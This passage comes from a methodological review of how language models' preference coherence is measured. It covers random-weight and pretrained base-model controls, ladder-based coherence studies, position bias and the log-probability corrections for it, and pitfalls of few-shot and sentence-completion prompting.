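- **Trained embeddings with random layers** keep the vectors that represent each token at the input and output, and randomise the rest. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar trained vectors, so this network still has some knowledge from human text.
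- **Shuffled weights** are the trained numbers in a random arrangement within each matrix. This preserves unusually large values, which a bell curve with the same variance would mostly lack.

The scale of the random weights strongly affects how an untrained network behaves. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) made 156 untrained runs by randomising the weights inside the layers of trained models at many different scales. At small scales, the representations of the tokens in a document mostly collapsed onto a few directions. At large scales, they mostly turned to noise, and documents became hard to tell apart. Eight trained models from five families all fell in a small region between these extremes. A badly chosen scale could therefore make an untrained control look worse, or more orderly, than it would at another scale.

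A random network is a tougher control when its weights keep the trained model's scale. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared step-zero, re-randomised and embedding-preserving versions of Pythia, and found that the versions with matched weight scale resembled the trained model more closely than the step-zero network. For preference coherence, re-randomised weights would be a sensible main control. Adding the version with trained embeddings would show how much order comes from word similarity alone.

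Each variant also needs several seeds, since a single random network may have an unusual bias. Using too few also makes differences harder to establish statistically. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) tested how well the internal activity of small language models predicts people's brain activity as they read, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect correlation. On one set of sentences, five models trained on English stories averaged 0.122 and three random networks averaged 0.064. Every English-trained model scored higher than every random one, but with only three random networks the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Random networks need no training, so a preference study could easily use dozens.

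### Random networks in other measurements

Parra's results also show why an untrained network can be a better reference than theoretical chance. Models trained on computer code scored 0.069 on the same sentences, almost exactly the same as networks with random weights. Compared with zero, that score would look like a modest success. On another set of brain recordings, random networks scored 0.175 and English-trained ones 0.170, so training added nothing measurable. Parra describes the random networks as a reference for what training adds, "not a chance level".

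Heap and colleagues found a similar problem in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In automated interpretability, a language model reads text that activates a feature and describes the feature. It then uses that description to judge whether the activating words in other passages are marked correctly. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

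Heap and colleagues ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a version that received a new random vector for every token, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. A feature that responded to the word "vegetables" in a fully re-randomised network scored 0.96, and one that responded to "old" in a step-zero network scored 0.97.

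Such features are easy to describe because random layers still give the same word a similar representation each time. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the networks when they calculated how many different tokens activate each feature. The trained model's features became more varied in later layers, while those of the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The average score did not show this effect of training. Cycle rate could have the same weakness because it does not measure what a ranking is based on.

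Researchers can also randomise the tool used to analyse a model instead of the model itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values and found that its features were nearly as interpretable as those of a fully trained one (0.87 against 0.90).

Networks with random weights sometimes score worse than trained ones. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) detect concepts such as animals or emotions by checking which of a model's activations are positive and which are negative. They also tested randomly initialised versions of three models. The average score for separating a concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary fell from 0.80 to 0.61 in Qwen 3.5-4B, from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemma 3-4B and from 0.84 to 0.68 in Mistral 7B. The random versions passed the detection threshold on 0, 0 and 11 of 175 concepts, respectively.

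The control succeeds because the measurement detects structure in the trained models and very little in the random ones. But Nalagatla and colleagues used only one seed per model, and the random scores are still above 0.5, which they attribute to similarities between token vectors that survive the random layers. Part of the excess may come from selecting the best of thousands of numbers for each concept, since even arbitrary sets of words can reach scores above 0.6 in the trained models.

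The experiment closest to a preference test comes from psychology. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) had untrained networks play a game with four slot machines, choosing one machine on each of 200 turns, and then trained other models to predict their choices. Xie scored the predictions by the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual choice, so lower is better. Predicting that all four machines are equally likely scores log 4, or 1.386.

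Even with full knowledge of a random transformer's choice probabilities, the score was 1.353, about as uncertain as a choice among 3.87 equally likely machines. The transformer was therefore close to chance but not quite at it. Newly trained neural networks scored 1.355, capturing more than 90% of the little predictable structure there was. A simple model that learns each machine's value from its rewards scored 1.386, no better than uniform guessing. A random recurrent network (an older architecture that reads its input one step at a time) was closer to chance than the transformer, at 1.385.

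Xie's result suggests that an untrained transformer's choices can contain a faint but learnable pattern, and that whether a researcher finds it depends on the model fitted to the choices. It doesn't show that the pattern is a ranking. The networks were small, they chose among slot machines instead of described outcomes, and the models that successfully predicted their choices could learn patterns that no set of fixed utilities can express.

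### The missing test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured preference coherence in an untrained network. Utility Engineering uses randomly generated utilities as a baseline, rather than a network with random weights. Mazeika and colleagues drew these utilities from a normal distribution, within the range −3 to 3, and correlated them with the utilities they had measured under different wordings of the prompt, to show that the high correlations between wordings were not trivial. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 500 outcomes would usually fall between −0.09 and 0.09.

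This baseline rules out arbitrary rankings that change with every prompt. It can't rule out a stable ranking by a superficial feature such as length, because an option's length stays roughly the same when the question around it changes. It also provides no comparison for cycle rate or held-out accuracy, since the artificial utilities form a perfect ranking by construction. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* fits null models to a model's own choices, which also doesn't require an untrained network.

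The missing experiment would be simple to run on open models. Researchers would have re-randomised copies of an instruct model compare pairs of the 500 outcomes in both orders. They would test the original model the same way, restricting both to the answers "A" and "B" and using the same scoring. With sampled answers, the cycle rate of the randomised copies would probably be near 25%, which would make it hard to attribute the low rates of large assistants to architecture or scoring code. With thresholded log-probabilities, the result is much less certain.

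If the random copies were coherent, comparing their rankings would help explain why. Random weights should produce a different arbitrary score with each seed, so the rankings of different copies would probably have little in common. Architecture could therefore explain a low cycle rate more easily than it could explain the similarity between large trained models' utilities.

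## Pretrained base models

Unlike a random network, a base model encodes facts such as what a kayak is and that people dread asteroid impacts. It differs from the instruct model built on it only in lacking post-training, so it is the most natural control for what post-training adds to preference coherence.

Researchers have rarely used pretrained base models as controls for preference coherence. All seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, published in June 2026, are post-trained. One of its two authors told a reader that every earlier paired-choice utility experiment the author knew of also used only post-trained models.

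Part of the reason is probably practical, since commercial services mostly host instruct models. To test a single base model, GLM-4.5 Base, *Incoherent Values?* had to self-host it on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. This cost about $228, while the post-trained version cost about $10 through a hosting service.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

*Incoherent Values?*, by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, starts from the idea that if a model prefers some outcome to X, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to X. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. One of the resulting seven-tier ladders has "A human is happy for ten minutes" in the middle, a faint flicker of contentment at the bottom and the most intense happiness of the person's life at the top.

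Another assistant, GPT-5.5, then checked 146 ladders, and 100 passed. A ladder passed if GPT-5.5 nearly always preferred the higher of two tiers, put all seven shuffled tiers in the intended order, and found no clear evidence that most steps changed something besides the intended property.

Each tier was then paired with the same 30 comparison statements, such as one alligator being saved from death. Models answered each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and the ladder outcome's win rate is the share of answers that chose it. The seven win rates against one comparison statement form a curve, so each model has 3,000 curves. A coherent model's curves should never go down.

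The study scores the curves in four main ways:

- Strict monotonicity is the share of curves in which the win rate never falls from one tier to the next. Ties are allowed.
- The isotonic fit compares a curve with the closest one that moves in only one direction. It gives the share of variation in the win rates (R²) that this smoother curve reproduces, with 1 as a perfect fit. The researchers try both a rising and a falling curve and keep the better result.
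- The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks whether the individual answers favour higher tiers more than chance would explain. The study reports the share of curves with a significant trend.
- The predictive test checks whether knowing the tier helps to predict choices that the fitting did not use.

For the predictive test, the researchers fit this model to 80% of the tier–comparison pairs in a ladder:

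P(ladder outcome chosen) = σ( α + β(t − 4) + γ(c) )

Here t is the tier, γ(c) accounts for how hard comparison statement c is to beat, and σ turns any number into a probability. The coefficient β measures the effect of moving up one tier. The researchers score predictions for the other 20% by AUC, the chance that an answer choosing the ladder outcome had a higher predicted probability than an answer rejecting it, which is 0.5 for guessing. They repeat the procedure 200 times with shuffled tiers, and the ladder passes if the true tiers predict significantly better than the shuffled ones.

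| Measure | GLM-4.5 Base | Post-trained GLM-4.5, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly monotone curves | 10.1% | 79.5% |
| Mean isotonic R² | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Curves with a significant trend | 87.4% | 79.1% |
| Ladders passing the predictive test | 99% | 98% |
| Mean AUC | 0.794 | 0.942 |
| Mean AUC with shuffled tiers | 0.592 | 0.698 |

Post-training changed the model greatly by the first measure. The next three measures show almost no difference or slightly favour the base model. The AUC is lower for the base model, but using the true tiers instead of shuffled ones raises it by a similar amount in both models (0.20 and 0.24).

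Strict monotonicity magnifies small differences because all six steps in a curve must go the right way. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 10.1% would mean that 68% of steps went the right way, and 79.5% would mean 96%. That is still a large gap, but some or all of it could come from how the researchers scored the two models.

### Ties and tiny dips

The post-trained models answered at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable answer almost every time. Ten repetitions of the same question therefore produce nearly identical answers, so most win rates are close to 0, 0.5 or 1, and neighbouring tiers often tie. The base model was scored using log-probabilities, which can distinguish a win rate of 0.52 from one of 0.51.

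Consider two made-up curves, from the lowest tier to the highest:

- Base model: 0.41, 0.44, 0.47, 0.52, 0.51, 0.56, 0.60
- Instruct model: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1

The base model's curve rises almost steadily and has an isotonic R² of 0.998, but it fails the strict test because of a dip of 0.01. The instruct model's curve passes, although it separates the seven tiers into only two groups. If we count every win rate above 0.5 as a full win, the base model's curve becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and also passes, even though its preferences haven't changed.

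The dip isn't a cycle either, because the base model still picks both the fourth and the fifth tier over the comparison statement more than half the time. If it also picks the fifth tier over the fourth more often than not, the dip violates strong stochastic transitivity, the stricter condition on choice rates, but the majority choices fit one ranking.

A model whose choices don't depend on the tiers can also pass, because a flat curve never falls. This seems to affect the study's top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. It passes on 80.1% of curves but has a significant trend on only 58.0%, so at least 22% of its curves pass without one. The researchers describe its average curves as notably flat. By contrast, if a model's win rates were in random order with no ties, only one curve in 5,040 would pass.

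How much this matters for GLM-4.5 Base depends on how the researchers turned its log-probabilities into win rates. The supplement lists "log-probability scoring" with one output token but does not describe the conversion. Its formula for win rates counts answers, and the trend test also needs counts, which log-probabilities do not supply by themselves. There are at least three possibilities:

1. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of "A" and "B" to add up to one and averaged them over both orders. Exact ties would then be very rare, and the artefact would have its full effect.
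2. They converted the probabilities into 20 simulated or rounded answers. Some ties would appear, and some small dips would remain.
3. They recorded only the more probable letter in each order. Every win rate would be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the comparison with the post-trained model would be much fairer.

The published numbers seem to rule out the third. If win rates could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, a curve that rises overall but dips somewhere would have an isotonic R² of at most 0.917. At least 77.3% of the base model's curves must rise and dip in this way, because 87.4% have a significant upward trend and only 10.1% never fall. Even if every other curve fitted perfectly, the average could not exceed 0.936, but the reported average is 0.964. The base model's win rates must therefore have included finer values, so tiny dips could have caused failures.

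This calculation assumes that the trends go upward, and the supplement is inconsistent about their direction. It describes the trend test as one-sided, counting only a preference for higher tiers, but elsewhere cites GLM-4.5 Base as an example of a strong trend in the wrong direction. Most curves can't fit both descriptions. If the second is right, the base model systematically chose worse outcomes, and the first thing to check would be whether the scoring code had swapped the options. The predictive test can't show which description is right, because it would also pass if β were negative.

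The supplement defines two other measures that would help. One estimates how often chance alone would break a curve's order, and the other counts only dips too large for sampling error to explain. Its tables give neither for any model. The base model also has no score for direct comparisons between tiers of the same ladder, which the researchers attribute to a lack of available processors. Its post-trained counterpart agrees with the intended order in 98.6% of these comparisons.

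The researchers' summary of *Incoherent Values?* presents the GLM-4.5 result as strong support for the view that a base model is a superposition of many characters, from which post-training selects. The low pass rate is weak evidence for this view. If every character prefers higher tiers, each character's curve rises, and so does any fixed mixture of the curves. The combined curve would dip only if the characters disagreed about the order of the tiers or if the mixture changed with the wording. Disagreement is plausible for some of the 29 ladders on US politics and policies, but less plausible for a person's happiness.

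Two assistants, Claude and GPT-5.5, wrote and checked the ladders. If a base model consistently ordered the tiers of a political ladder differently than the assistants did, the study would count this as incoherence.

GLM-4.5 Base still responds systematically to the difference between tiers. The predictive test shows this on 99 of 100 ladders, counting trends in either direction, so some of the structure in the model's choices predates post-training. The claim that post-training raised coherence from about 10% to about 80% can't be supported without rescoring both models by the same method. Researchers could read log-probabilities from both models, since the post-trained GLM-4.5 also has public weights. They could also ignore dips below a fixed size, or fit utilities directly to the probabilities, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does after normalising the probabilities of the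 possible answers. A dip of 0.01 has almost no effect on such a fit.

### Task preferences inside Gemma

Looking at a model's internal activity avoids the answer format altogether. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* is a report from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. It compares the base and instruct versions of Google's Gemma-3-27B.

The instruct model first chose between pairs of tasks, such as maths problems, requests for fiction and harmful requests, and carried out the one it chose. The researcher fitted Thurstonian utilities to its choices among 10,000 tasks. Utilities from three repetitions of the procedure correlated with the first set at 0.94.

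The researcher then trained linear probes to predict each task's utility from a model's internal activity as it read that task alone. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results. Training chooses the weights that predict utility best. In the more demanding test, the researcher trained the probe on 11 topics and used it to predict utilities in a twelfth.

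| Source of the probe's input | Correlation on an unseen topic |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B instruct | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-27B base | 0.63 |
| Separate text-embedding model | 0.35 |

The embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, shows how much can be predicted from a general description of the task alone. The three correlations correspond to 67%, 40% and 12% of variance explained.

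All three probes predict the instruct model's choices. The 0.63 result shows that the base model's representation of a task already contains much of the information needed to predict what the assistant will choose. It does not measure the base model's coherence, because the base model never chose anything. The gap between the two versions was largest for harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, maths and coding, all of which developers emphasise in post-training.

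The report offers two explanations for the base model's result. The base model may represent what the character it is playing would value, and the assistant may reuse that mechanism. Alternatively, the base model may have only descriptive features that happen to correlate with the assistant's preferences, just as a representation of "this leads to food" would correlate with a hungry animal's choices.

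An experiment on the instruct model suggests how to tell these apart. When the prompt told the model that it hated or loved something, such as cheese, the model's choices and the probe's scores shifted together. The two shifts correlated at 0.95 on the tasks the prompt targeted. A fixed description of the task would not change with the prompt. Repeating the test on the base model, with a character description in place of the instruction, would show whether its representations are evaluative too.

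A reader of the report questioned whether the comparison was fair. The instruct probe used the activity at a marker that opens the model's turn in a conversation. The base model had not been trained on that marker, so its probe used the activity at the last token of the task. The researcher acknowledged that the report should make this clearer and planned to average the activity over the whole prompt. The researcher also pointed out that post-training might teach a model to gather information at the marker, in which case a better probe score would not mean stronger preferences.

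The reader proposed a crossed design, in which researchers would measure both models' choices and use each model's activity to predict both sets. If each model's choices were predicted better by its own activity than by the other model's, it would be harder to attribute the gap to one model's activity summarizing the task better. The design requires choices from the base model, so researchers would again face the problem of getting it to answer.

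### Which values a base model favours

Christian and colleagues questioned base models without lettered options in their January 2026 study of reward models, described earlier. They ranked 82 nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each as a one-word answer. Half of their 54 prompts asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and the other half asked for something bad.

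Gemma favoured words about relationships and Llama favoured words about achievement with the positive prompts, as in the reward models. The pattern reversed with the negative prompts in both the base and instruct models. A model that merely used the word "love" more often would have ranked it high with both kinds of prompt, so the reversal shows that the base models' answers depended on the question. A coherence study could use the same check by asking which outcome is worse as well as which is better.

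Christian and colleagues also express the difference between two models as a reward. Let π₁(y|x) and π₂(y|x) be the probabilities that two models give to answer y after prompt x. Then

r(x,y) = c(x) + β · log( π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) )

is the reward that would turn the first model into the second under a standard form of reinforcement learning. The constant β sets the scale, and c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Going from Gemma to Llama instruct models, this reward favoured "Freedom" over "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes, and the gap mostly grew with size. (The researchers weighted the score by each word's probability, so that words neither model would use did not dominate.)

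The formula applies to any two models, including a base model and its instruct version. If the implied reward hardly varied across a list of outcomes, post-training would have left the base model's ranking of them mostly unchanged. Nobody appears to have published this calculation for the 500 outcomes.

Pairs of reward models from another research group still showed the inherited difference after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. But the group's training method is designed to preserve the underlying model's ability to generate text, and this may also preserve its biases.

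Earlier work on values in language models mostly measured which values models favour when values conflict. Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, used GPT-4 to write 1,360 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, and listed the values behind each action. In one, a guest must decide whether to eat a dish they dislike that a friend has cooked, which sets care for the friend against honesty. A model's score for a value is the number of times the model chose that value minus the number of times the model rejected it, adjusted for how often the value appears. For truthfulness, GPT-4-turbo scored 9.4% and Mixtral-8x7B scored −9.7%.

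Comparing the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-70B on these dilemmas can help show whether post-training changed the model's priorities. Like other measures of which values a model favors, this comparison provides little evidence about coherence. A score near zero could come from a careful balance between values or from random choice.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, examined whether models' answers stay the same when a question is rephrased or translated. Base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones, and about equally consistent on every topic. Fine-tuned models, like the 165 people in the study, were less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights.

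This does not directly contradict the ladder result, because stable answers need not fit a ranking. A model with firm cyclical preferences would be perfectly consistent under rephrasing, and so would one that always gave the same uninformative answer. The uniform scores across topics may be a sign of the latter, since some topics were harder than others for both people and fine-tuned models.

The scoring method can also change the result within a single model. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) found that common methods for measuring values gave considerably different results when only the prompt or option format changed. Sequence perplexity, which scores how probable a whole answer is as text, was the most robust. It suits base models because they are trained to predict text, but researchers have to adjust the scores for the length and familiarity of each answer.

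### How clean a base model is

Some researchers use "base model" loosely. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* counts an instruct model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, among its "base models". Even a checkpoint released as a base model may have learned something about being an assistant.

Base models can learn about assistants from two main sources in their pretraining data. Developers now often add instruction-like data, such as questions with worked answers, to the last part of pretraining. Web text collected since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also contains conversations with assistants, articles about them and text they generated. A model that learns to predict this material can learn how assistants answer forced choices, and perhaps which outcomes they tend to prefer.

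A high score from a modern base model is harder to interpret because the coherence could come from human writing or from the outputs of post-trained models in its training data. In the second case, comparing the base and instruct versions would understate what post-training contributes. But instruction-like data can also help a base model follow the question format, so the cleanest control, a base model trained without such data, may also be the hardest to test.

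Talkie is a much cleaner control for the influence of modern assistants. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a base model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. If this model ranked outcomes consistently, modern assistants could hardly be the source of that consistency.

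The filtering was imperfect. The 13-billion-parameter model can reproduce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some modern documents were misdated or some old ones had introductions added later. The training data could therefore also contain a little modern writing about machines, but far less than a web crawl does.

Talkie also has a post-trained version, but modern assistants influenced its training. Levine and colleagues began with question-and-answer pairs from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used preference optimisation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and finally trained the model on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this introduces modern behaviour. An earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after reinforcement learning.

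The base version is therefore the useful control for a coherence study. The developers also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation, and offer it for controlled comparisons on their download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. Giving both base models the same pairs would vary the training text while holding the architecture fixed. If the twin were much more coherent, modern text would be the likely reason, although scanning errors in the old documents also make Talkie a weaker model.

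The outcomes would need some editing, because a model that knows only the world of 1930 can compare a horse with a kayak, but not some AIs gaining Japanese citizenship with a fall in the price of smartphones. On ordinary benchmarks, removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between Talkie and its twin.

No published study appears to have measured Talkie's preference coherence as of December 2026, but there is some evidence about the content of its values. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, *The Economist* put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 models. Nearly all gave secular and socially liberal answers. Talkie was the notable exception, and its answers were significantly more conservative. Mediafax does not specify which version of Talkie the magazine used. If it was the post-trained one, the old text it learned from still influenced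 its answers after training with Claude.

Other historical models would allow a finer comparison. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several with both base and tuned versions, and measures how well each predicts text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The base version of TypewriterLM, trained on text up to 1913, scores 1.235 on text from before its cutoff. One form of instruction tuning leaves this almost unchanged at 1.227, while another raises it to 1.958. Testing all three versions on the same choices would show whether coherence changes when a model learns to follow instructions but otherwise predicts text much as before.

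## Comparison models that cannot follow the question format

A coherence score describes a model's preferences only if the model's answers refer to the options. When an assistant model answers "A", the letter nearly always refers to the outcome printed after "Option A". A base model has had little or no training in answering this way, so its letters may have nothing to do with the outcomes. It can then score no better than chance even if it ranks the outcomes consistently.

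Liu and colleagues found this problem in three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, before they trained any models on political opinions. They gave each model survey questions with two to five numbered options and recorded the option whose number had the highest logit, the raw score a model computes for a token before converting scores into probabilities. The questions came in six sets, two for each way of dividing the US public (by party, education or religion). In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and set, the model picked the first option on every question. In the other five, it picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions (74 of 78 in the lowest case).

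Liu and colleagues declined to interpret these outputs as value preferences and left them out of their analysis. Their main measure is the share of a model's answers that match one group's majority answer, counting only answers that match either group's. For a model that always picks the first option, this share depends only on how often each group's majority answer is listed first. The result could look like a political leaning even though the model ignored the content of the questions.

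A coherence study that presents each pair in both orders would record every pair as 50–50 and report a cycle rate of about 25%. The result would be the same whether the model had a ranking it could not express or no ranking at all.

### What can go wrong with an answer

| Problem | What the researcher sees | After averaging both orders |
|---|---|---|
| No valid answer | Most of the probability goes to tokens other than "A" and "B" | Missing data, or a score based on a small remainder |
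| A fixed letter or position | The same letter in both orders | Close to 50–50 on every pair |
| A letter not tied to its option | Letters that vary between questions but do not follow an option when it moves | Close to 50–50 |
| A question read as text to continue | A valid letter that the model did not mean as a choice | Any pattern, including a misleading ranking |

Even assistant models sometimes fail to give a valid answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which asks models to choose between investment portfolios, the instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B assigned about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the option letters.

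When researchers swap the options in the usual way, Option A still comes first, so a model that always picks the letter "A" gives the same answers as one that always picks the first option. To separate the two biases, a researcher has to print Option B first in some of the prompts. The distinction matters little for the score, since both biases push the average towards 50–50, but it matters for choosing a remedy. New labels might help with a preference for the letter "A", but not with a preference for whatever comes first.

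A model's letter answers can also vary from question to question without referring to either option. For example, a model might answer "B" whenever money is mentioned, regardless of which option mentions it. Its answers would look responsive, and no single letter would dominate, but the model would give the same letter after the options were swapped.

The hardest failure to notice occurs when a model outputs a valid option letter that isn't its answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. Scoring software typically keeps only the letter. Chan and colleagues have also seen base models turn the answer into part of a new question asking whether the answer above is true or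 false.

### How a position bias hides a ranking

The effect of a bias is easiest to calculate in log-odds. If a model answers "A" with probability p and "B" otherwise, the log-odds of "A" are log(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 1 to about 73%. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

Let b be the model's bias towards "A", and let d be the true utility of x minus that of y, both in units of log-odds. The log-odds of answering "A" are

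- b + d when x is Option A
- b − d when y is Option A

The model picks x by answering "A" in the first order and "B" in the second. Averaging the two probabilities gives

p(x,y) = ½ [ σ(b + d) + 1 − σ(b − d) ]

Suppose the bias toward "A" is 4 and the utility of x exceeds that of y by 1. The model answers "A" 99.3% of the time when x is Option A and 95.3% of the time when y is. The average probability of picking x is ½ (0.993 + 0.047), or 0.52. With no bias, it would be σ(1), or 0.73.

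Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities recovers the gap exactly:

½ [ (b + d) − (b − d) ] = ½ (5 − 3) = 1

Position bias has the same sign in both orders, while the utility gap changes sign, so subtracting the result in one order from the result in the other cancels the bias and leaves the gap. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* corrects for position in this way before testing whether choices are transitive.

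Averaging probabilities cancels the direction of the bias, but still pushes the result towards 50–50. Small utility gaps lose the largest share of their distance from 50–50:

| Utility gap | Probability of picking x, no bias | Average over both orders, bias of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.94 |

For three outcomes with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the chance of a cycle is 12.7% without a bias. With a bias of 4 and averaged probabilities, it is 24.8%, almost the same as for coin flips, even though the utilities and the ranking have not changed.

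Sampling makes the problem worse. With a gap of 1 and a bias of 4, there is a 58% chance that all 20 answers to a pair are "A", which the standard procedure records as exactly 0.50. Averaging log-odds doesn't help, because ten "A"s out of ten correspond to infinite log-odds, so the correction needs the model's probabilities.

The correction works even if position bias differs from pair to pair, as long as the bias is the same in both orders of a given pair. It cannot remove a tendency to pick the longer option, because that tendency follows the option when the order changes and so looks exactly like a preference.

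If GLM-4.5 Base had a strong position bias and the researchers averaged its probabilities, its win rates on the ladders of outcomes would all have been close to 0.5, so small irregularities could more easily have changed their order.

### Order effects as indifference

Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as a sign of indifference. A model that values two options equally still has to give an answer, and they argue that models have learned to handle this by always picking the same letter. In close calls, GPT-4o often picked "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

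They offer two pieces of evidence that a constant "A" can indicate indifference. First, they fitted utilities with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging turns a constant "A" into 50–50, and it markedly improved the prediction of held-out choices across a wide range of models. Second, when GPT-4o chose between money and a car, it consistently picked the car when the amount was $1,000 and the money when it was $10,000, but at $3,000 it picked "A" in both orders. One would expect indifference somewhere between the two amounts where its preference was clear.

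This is good evidence that order effects are compatible with real preferences. It is weaker evidence for indifference, because a constant bias that outweighs a small preference would produce the same answers. Averaging cancels the direction of the bias whatever its cause, so the fit should improve in both cases. In the car example, suppose GPT-4o has a bias of 4 towards "A" and prefers the car to $3,000 by 1. It will answer "A" in both orders nearly every time. If it prefers $10,000 to the car by 8, it will almost always pick the money.

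The probabilities could distinguish indifference from a hidden preference. An indifferent model should have the same log-odds of "A" in both orders, such as 4 and 4, while a model with a hidden preference should have different log-odds, such as 5 and 3. Ten samples in each order will rarely reveal the difference, because both models would answer "A" almost every time.

Treating order effects as ties has little effect on a capable assistant's ranking, because option order mostly affects its choices between outcomes with similar utilities. Only the ranking among those outcomes becomes less precise. If a base model picks the first option on every question, the same rule implies that it is indifferent between a kayak and an asteroid impact, and its scores would measure the size of its bias toward the first option.

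The rule may also affect the trend with capability. Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer as models grow. Averaging probabilities would therefore pull the weaker models closer to 50–50, and some of their apparent incoherence could be position bias.

### Reading the probabilities

Log-probability scoring is the simplest fix. It removes sampling noise, gives the researcher a number even when the model rarely produces either letter, and makes the log-odds correction possible.

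Liu and colleagues read their base models' choices from logits, so using logits does not by itself solve the problem. They report only which option had the highest logit. Correcting for the bias toward the first option requires knowing how far that option was ahead and whether its lead shrank when a different option came first. Their result shows that these outputs are unusable as choices, but leaves open whether the logits also reflected a ranking of the options.

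The method has its own distortions. If the two letters together receive 1% of the probability, their ratio may depend on something other than the options. For example, a base model may give "A" a higher probability because it expects the next sentence to begin with the word "A". A letter can also correspond to several tokens, with and without a space in front. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* adds up the probabilities of all the tokens for the same letter, which matters when comparing models with different tokenisers.

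### Worked examples in the prompt

Another fix is to put a few answered questions before the real one. A base model predicts how a document continues, so after four questions with one-letter answers it will probably produce another letter. This addresses missing answers and may also make the model treat the question as one to answer.

Chan and colleagues accept that worked examples could in theory control for whether a model is following the instructions, but warn that this often fails in practice because the model may only imitate superficial features of the examples, such as their format or how often each label appears. If three of four examples have the answer "A", the model may answer "A" to the next question because of that pattern. Balancing the letters helps, but the order of the examples could still affect the answer.

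Examples that show a model the question format can also affect the preferences it expresses. An example in which someone prefers a horse to a kayak gives the model evidence about the character whose answers it is predicting, so its answers may form a more consistent ranking than they would without the example. Examples about facts avoid this, but may lead the model to treat the preference question as factual too.

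A reasonable compromise is to use several sets of examples with neutral questions, such as which option contains an animal, and give the same sets to the instruct model. If the base model's ranking changes from one set to another, the examples are affecting the ranking.

### Completing a sentence

A researcher can also drop the letters. The prompt might read "Offered a horse or a kayak, she chose the", and the researcher measures the preference as the difference between the log-probabilities of "horse" and "kayak". This suits base models because they learned to predict the next token in pretraining.

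But a sentence can favour one completion for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Chan and colleagues tested this with logic problems on 13 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one type of problem, the prompt states that if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. It then states that Ann had lunch and ends with "Therefore", so the valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. In the other type, the second statement is that Sam made dinner, which does not imply that Ann had lunch.

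Most of the models usually completed both types of prompt (7,600 of each) with the clause that had appeared only once, which is the right conclusion in the first type and a fallacy in the second. A researcher who had used only the first type might have concluded that the models could reason logically. A preference prompt that mentions one option more often than the other could produce the same kind of pattern.

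Sentence completion can make a base model look more coherent than it is, whereas a letter bias makes it look less coherent. If a model gives "horse" a higher probability than "kayak" in almost any sentence because the word is more familiar, it will seem to prefer horses. This bias can pass for a coherent preference because a fixed score for each option never produces a cycle, even if the scores are arbitrary, as in an untrained network.

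One correction is to subtract how probable each option is after a neutral opening:

score(x) = log P(x | choice prompt) − log P(x | neutral prompt)

A researcher should also check whether the resulting ranking still follows how long or familiar the options are. The method is awkward for most of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, which are whole sentences of different lengths.

### Giving both models the same prompt

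The base model usually receives plain text, while the instruct model receives text in a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's. A difference in coherence between the two models could therefore come from the prompt format.

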